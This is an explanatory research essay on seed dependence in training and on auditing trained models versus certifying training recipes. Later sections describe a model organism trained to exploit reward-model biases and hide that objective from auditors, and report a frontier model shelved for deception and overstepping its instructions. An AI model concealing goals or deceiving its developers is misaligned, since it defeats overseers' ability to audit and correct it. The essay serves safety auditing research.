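Here S is the training set and f is a function, meaning a particular set of answers to the test examples. The left side is the probability that training ends with a network that computes f. The right side, P_B, is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits the training set, meaning it gets every training example right. It equals P(f) / P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights give f and P(S) is the probability that they fit the training set.

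Random weights almost never fit a large training set, so Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, which describes very wide networks with random weights. In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The test had 100 images, so there were about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, each counted as a different function. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of a million training runs, and the same functions dominated among random weights. For each of these functions, the probability of reaching it by training and the estimated P_B usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Agreement was similar with other architectures, other data and several variants of SGD.

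This is strong evidence that bias greatly narrows the range of outcomes, but much weaker evidence about cases where two goals are almost equally likely. Suppose colour and shape were equally common among random weights that fit the data. If the ratio among trained agents differed from that by a factor of ten, training could produce one goal in 91% of runs and the other in 9%.

Mingard and colleagues expect the formula to work less well when the bias is weak. They suggest it works because some functions are many orders of magnitude more common than others, which outweighs everything else that affects training. When they weakened the bias by randomising 20% of the training labels, the formula agreed much less closely with the results of training. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random weights but only 24.3% under training. The formula may therefore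 be least reliable when two features are nearly equal, which is also when the seed is most likely to matter.

Another problem is that two networks count as the same function if they give the same answers to all 100 test images, even if one uses colour and the other uses shape. To apply the formula to learned goals, an experimenter would have to include cue-conflict examples in the test.

### Basins that trap some runs

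The best evidence for lock-in comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They analysed McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT by blending the weights of two copies, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one copy to the other. If the loss stays low all the way, the copies are in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier at α is

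L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

where L is the loss. If both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.6, the barrier there is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, using ordinary MNLI examples.

The copies formed two groups, the smaller with 12 members. The groups had almost the same average accuracy on MNLI, 84.4% for the larger and 83.9% for the smaller. On HANS pairs that the word-overlap shortcut gets wrong, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%. Testing blends of the copies' weights on ordinary examples had therefore partly predicted how the copies would behave on unfamiliar ones. The division was not sharp, since copies near the border between the groups behaved more like those just across it.

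Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to recognise duplicate questions and compared them at three stages of training. Some copies near the border between the two groups later drifted into the one that generalised better. Copies near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre, so further training made them less likely to switch. Their position partway through training therefore helped predict where they would finish. But the two groups behaved fairly similarly on this task, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1 on questions with rearranged words.

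Changing the training recipe could remove most of the grouping. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. With BERT itself, the groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the final classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. So path dependence is a property of particular recipes, and a developer may be able to reduce it.

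*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* extends the RoBERTa result to large language models. The post suggests that after long pretraining, one set of features stands out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run uses it. Large models usually see their training text only once, which would make them more like BERT, so fine-tuning them would be path dependent. This is a conjecture. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, and larger models become more alike in how they predict ordinary text, which may suggest that fine-tuning them is less path dependent.

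### Predictable odds and unpredictable runs

A training recipe can have fixed, predictable odds of producing each goal even if nobody can predict a single run, as with a fair coin. People debating whether retraining would give the same goal often mistakenly treat differences between runs as evidence that the recipe's bias does not decide the outcome.

Both accounts are true of Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment with headlights and wheels. Which feature a network learns in a given run depends on its random starting weights, but the two are equally likely because the training recipe treats them alike.

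Mingard and colleagues' formula also predicts how often training will produce each goal. If 75% of the random networks that fit the data follow colour and 25% follow shape, the formula implies that about 75% of training runs will follow colour. Two runs would then follow the same feature with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Even if the formula were exactly right, retraining would change the goal about 37.5% of the time.

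If the 12% share of BERT copies in the smaller group is the true rate, two developers who each fine-tuned one copy with the same recipe would get copies from different groups about 21% of the time. They could still use the same estimate of the odds, unless minor differences in implementation changed the odds themselves. Repeating one recipe with many seeds cannot rule out that effect, because the implementation stays the same.

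Runs can agree even when the path of training matters. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, almost every seed leads to the shortcut because the network learns it first, and the shortcut then suppresses the better rule. The order of learning matters, but it is the same in every run. Hubinger allows for such cases, in which both a model's early training and the results of similar runs predict how the model will turn out.

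The term "path dependent" can also describe effects that don't involve chance. Brown and Young use it for maze agents whose preferences reflect goals from an earlier stage of training. A developer chooses those stages as part of the training setup, and Brown and Young could predict much of their effect.

Whether an early intervention lasts seems to depend on how equal the features are. Kleinman and colleagues briefly blocked one of two equivalent paths early in training, and the other path kept its advantage. Park and colleagues first taught networks to ignore texture, but a single pass through data with perfectly predictive textures undid most of the effect. These experiments differ in many other ways, so they only suggest a pattern. If it holds, early intervention would work best where chance would otherwise determine the outcome, and would do little against a strong bias.

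### More than a tie-breaker

Chance and inductive bias may do more than choose among policies that earn the maximum reward, although both accounts are easy to misread as limiting them to that role. In the maze with cheese near the top right corner, the cheese can appear anywhere in a 5-by-5 area, so going to the corner often fails to reach it. If training first found every policy that earns the maximum reward, and chance or bias only chose among them, the trained agents should always go to the cheese. In tests, they do not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner.

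One interpretation is that the network has learned several goals, which become active in different situations, such as near the cheese or near the corner. Not all of these goals would maximise reward if the agent pursued them alone, but an agent that heads for the corner and turns towards the cheese when it gets close to it could still collect nearly all the reward in training. The example is therefore better evidence against a single learned goal than against the priority of reward.

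Perhaps few people hold the strict tie-breaker view. A network that memorised the best action for every training maze would also earn the maximum reward, and nobody expects that network to be the usual result. Other experiments show that bias can outweigh performance. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, for example, relied more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicted the label better.

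A training recipe can therefore produce a proxy goal that earns slightly less reward than the intended one, so counting only the goals that earn exactly the same reward would understate the range of possible outcomes. Mingard and colleagues' formula has this limitation because it covers only networks that classify every training example correctly.

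## Auditing one trained model or certifying the training recipe

A developer about to release a model needs to know what that model has learned, whereas experiments with many seeds show what a training recipe tends to produce. Sellam and colleagues call a single trained model an "artifact" and the process that made it a "procedure". The procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method for drawing initial weights and the loss function, so the term means nearly the same thing as "training recipe".

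Most published findings about pretrained language models come from a few released models, and it is often unclear whether they hold for other models trained the same way. On most language tasks, the original BERT scores within the range of the 25 copies that Sellam and colleagues pretrained. But it beats all 25 at spotting duplicate questions, and does worse than they do at answering questions about a passage. Someone who had tested only the original might have reported both results as typical of BERT models. Chance may not fully explain these differences, because the copies' training setup differed slightly from the original's.

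To support a claim about one artifact, an experimenter can test it on more inputs until the uncertainty is small. A claim about a procedure also needs several runs. For such claims, Sellam and colleagues propose a method called the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. From the n trained models, draw n at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a set of test examples in the same way.
3. Average the drawn models' scores on the drawn examples.
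4. Do this many times and measure how much the average varies.

If there is only one model, step 1 picks it every time. The calculation then shows no variation between seeds, however large the true variation is, and adding test examples does not help.

### The odds after an audit

Suppose a training recipe produces an undesired goal in 20% of runs. An audit of individual trained models catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 models are bad and 800 are good. The audit passes 20 of the bad models and 760 of the good ones, so a model that passes has a 20/780 chance of being bad, or about 2.6%.

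If the developer then retrains with a new seed and skips the audit, the new model again has a 20% chance of being bad, because the audit tested only the first model and did not change the recipe.

In general, if p is the share of runs that turn out bad, s the share of bad models the audit catches and f the share of good models it wrongly fails, then

P(bad | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

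Passing the audit divides the odds that the model is bad by (1 − f) / (1 − s), which is 9.5 in this example, so the odds after the audit depend heavily on the odds before it.

| Share of runs that are bad | Model that passes is bad | Model that fails is bad | Unaudited retrained copy is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% | 99% | 90% |

An unaudited model from the best of these recipes is safer than an audited model from either of the others.

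In the table, the 20% represents variation between runs, but it could instead represent a developer's uncertainty about a recipe that gives every run the same goal. A pass would then lower the probability to 2.6% for every model trained later with that recipe, because either all of them are good or all of them are bad. The symbol classifiers come close to this case, since they all relied mainly on colour, but the maze agents split between the red and green channels. How far an audit applies to a retrained model therefore depends on how sensitive the recipe is to the seed.

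### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails the audit could train another one with a new seed. With the recipe that goes wrong in 90% of runs, 18.5% of models pass, so the developer would need about 5.4 runs on average to get one that does. That model would still have a 49% chance of being bad, the same as if the first run had passed. Bad models from this recipe outnumber good ones nine to one, so even though the audit catches most of them, almost as many bad models pass as good ones.

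In practice, nobody knows how often the recipe goes wrong, and the earlier failures are evidence about it. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the recipe goes wrong in 20% of runs or in 90%. If the first model passes, it has about an 11% chance of being bad. If four models fail and the fifth passes, the fifth has about a 48% chance of being bad. A developer who published only the final audit would omit the four failures, which roughly quadruple the estimated risk.

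A different audit of the passing model would be more useful than further retraining. If the new audit had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, passing it would lower the probability from 49% to about 9%. Repeating the first audit would probably help much less, since it would tend to miss the same models again.

The developer can also change the recipe, which is the only way to make future runs less likely to produce a bad model. Using the audit to decide when the recipe is good enough is risky, because changes that help models pass may affect only the behaviour the audit measures and leave the goal in place. The audit would then catch fewer than 90% of the bad models, and the developer could not tell this from the pass rate.

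### What audits of a planted goal found

The 90% in these examples is invented. To measure how many bad models a real audit catches, researchers need models they know are bad, so they make some on purpose. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues made a model with a hidden objective, and four teams of people investigated it. The model exploited known biases in reward models and concealed that it was doing so. For example, it might add a film recommendation to an answer unrelated to films.

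In a follow-up, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer those that exploited more of the biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
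3. It trained to keep the objective hidden when questioned.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five biases that had been left out. A model that had only learned a separate habit for each trained bias would not do this, so the result supports the view that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. It generalised less well to the missing biases under a different recipe, which trained it to imitate high-scoring answers instead of comparing pairs.

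Sheshadri and colleagues then tried several auditing techniques. In one, another language model questioned the target in 100 conversations at each stage of training. This revealed the objective before the third stage but almost never after it, even when the questioning model had been given the biases beforehand.

Two other techniques sampled text from the model outside its usual role as an assistant. On the original model, Marks and colleagues had found information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with one technique and 11.4% with the other. An auditor can draw many samples, and with 100 independent ones, the chance of at least one revealing answer is 70% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one. On the replication, both techniques almost always failed.

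Two models with the same kind of goal, from similar recipes, gave very different results under the same techniques. The base model and the second stage of training differed as well as the seed. But the comparison shows that s, the share of bad models an audit catches, can change with the model being audited, so researchers who measure it on one bad model cannot assume that it holds for another.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features. One feature was active when the model exploited any of several unrelated biases, and also when it read the training documents about them. However, in the original Llama, the feature responded to chemistry and other technical writing. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team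 to the hidden goal.

Both groups planted the goal deliberately, so their experiments provide no evidence about how often ordinary training produces a similar one. Four teams working on one model can show how often teams find that particular goal, but they can't establish that an audit catches 90% of bad models. Estimating s properly would take a varied collection of bad models, ideally including some that went wrong by accident.

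### What each kind of evidence can cover

The best argument for auditing single models is that an audit examines the model people will use. It can detect the effects of an unlucky seed, a configuration mistake or the choice of one checkpoint over another, even if nobody suspected them. Every user of a released model gets the same weights, so one audit covers all users.

Evidence about a recipe is available before training, so a developer can use it to decide whether to start an expensive run. Similarly, Brown and Young predicted a maze agent's preferences from its training history. The evidence also covers versions that do not exist yet, including those that other developers train with the same recipe. But a recipe that usually produces good models still produces some bad ones, and evidence about the recipe does not identify them.

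Auditing the model and certifying the recipe are most useful together, even with only a few runs. If all five runs of a recipe turn out good, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. But even at that rate, a new model that passed the audit above would have only about an 8% chance of being bad.

### Cheaper substitutes for repeating a run

The compute required is the main obstacle to gathering evidence about training recipes. The 25 BERT pretraining runs by Sellam and colleagues took about 43,200 TPU-hours. Fine-tuning experiments for each pretrained model took about 208 GPU-hours and another 8 TPU-hours, including a search for good settings and five repeats. BERT is tiny by current standards, and developers seldom repeat a frontier run just to test another seed.

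A developer could instead repeat the recipe at a small scale, enough times to estimate a failure rate. But that rate may change with model size. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the share of runs that succeeded rose as the networks grew. Some behaviours may also not appear in small models at all. Testing several sizes would reveal a trend, but the developer would still have to extrapolate it to the full-sized model and could check the result against only one run.

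A developer can also fine-tune the same full-sized base model many times to measure how reliably the later stages of training produce a certain behaviour. This costs a fraction of what repeating the full training would, but it cannot reveal differences that arise in pretraining, which was the larger source of variation in the BERT experiments. That limitation matters less while the developer keeps using the same base. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, models from one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, so some of what an audit finds may carry over between versions that share a base, but this result gives no such reassurance about a new base model.

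Intermediate checkpoints require almost no extra work, since the run produces them anyway. Sellam and colleagues released 28 of them for each of five runs. Checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared and whether it had settled by the end, which would have exposed the question-forming models that kept switching between rules. But all checkpoints from a run share the same initial weights and early history, so even a hundred of them are evidence about only that run.

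Disagreement training and forecasts from attention patterns can guide an audit, but neither gives the recipe's failure rate.

### Audit practice in late 2026

Outside assessments of frontier models used to focus on trained models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on frontier models. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research objects to relying on such tests, partly because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

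On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own tests. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal account that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. This audit kept the model from the public, but it could not show whether the same recipe with another seed would have produced the same behaviour, so any replacement would need its own tests.

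Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to let embedded evaluators help assess the alignment of training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not, arguing that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is too close to Anthropic, is too small and has no authority of its own. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

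OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments concern different parts of the problem:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, according to the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
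- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the questions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
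- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training runs.

Of these, Apollo's question about whether training encouraged subversion is the closest to a claim about the recipe. Assessors can study what a reward encourages without repeating the training run. But an agent can learn a preference that the reward never encouraged, as the yellow-line agents did, so a model could learn subversion even if training did not encourage it. Apollo will also examine whether tests can provoke subversion and whether any has occurred in internal use. Those findings would be more direct evidence about the models OpenAI already has.

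Transluce's review is relevant to the audit's error rates, s and f, whose values were assumed in every calculation above. METR's assessment should reveal a lot about one run. None of the four assignments, as described, involves repeating a run with a new seed, so they will provide little direct evidence about how often OpenAI's recipes go wrong.

OpenAI has also proposed something closer to certification. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim, which OpenAI calls an aspiration, is a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that industries such as aviation use to justify a judgement about risk. The proposal would move the decision to before release,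 but it would still apply to a particular run.

Critics have focused on access. Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI programme but considers it a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from safety researchers. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

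An auditor's deep access also does not guarantee that outsiders can check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example from a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If companies redact alignment audits as heavily, the public will learn whether a model passed but won't be able to judge how often such audits are wrong.

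Legal duties also tend to apply to models. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined in California law and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Such a rule needs a way to decide when a retrained version counts as a new model. The experiments with seeds suggest that sharing a recipe is not enough for two models to count as the same one. A version fine-tuned from an audited base starts with the base's weights and may keep many of its habits. If the model is instead pretrained from a new seed, all it shares with the audited one is the recipe and the probability of learning a given behavior under it.
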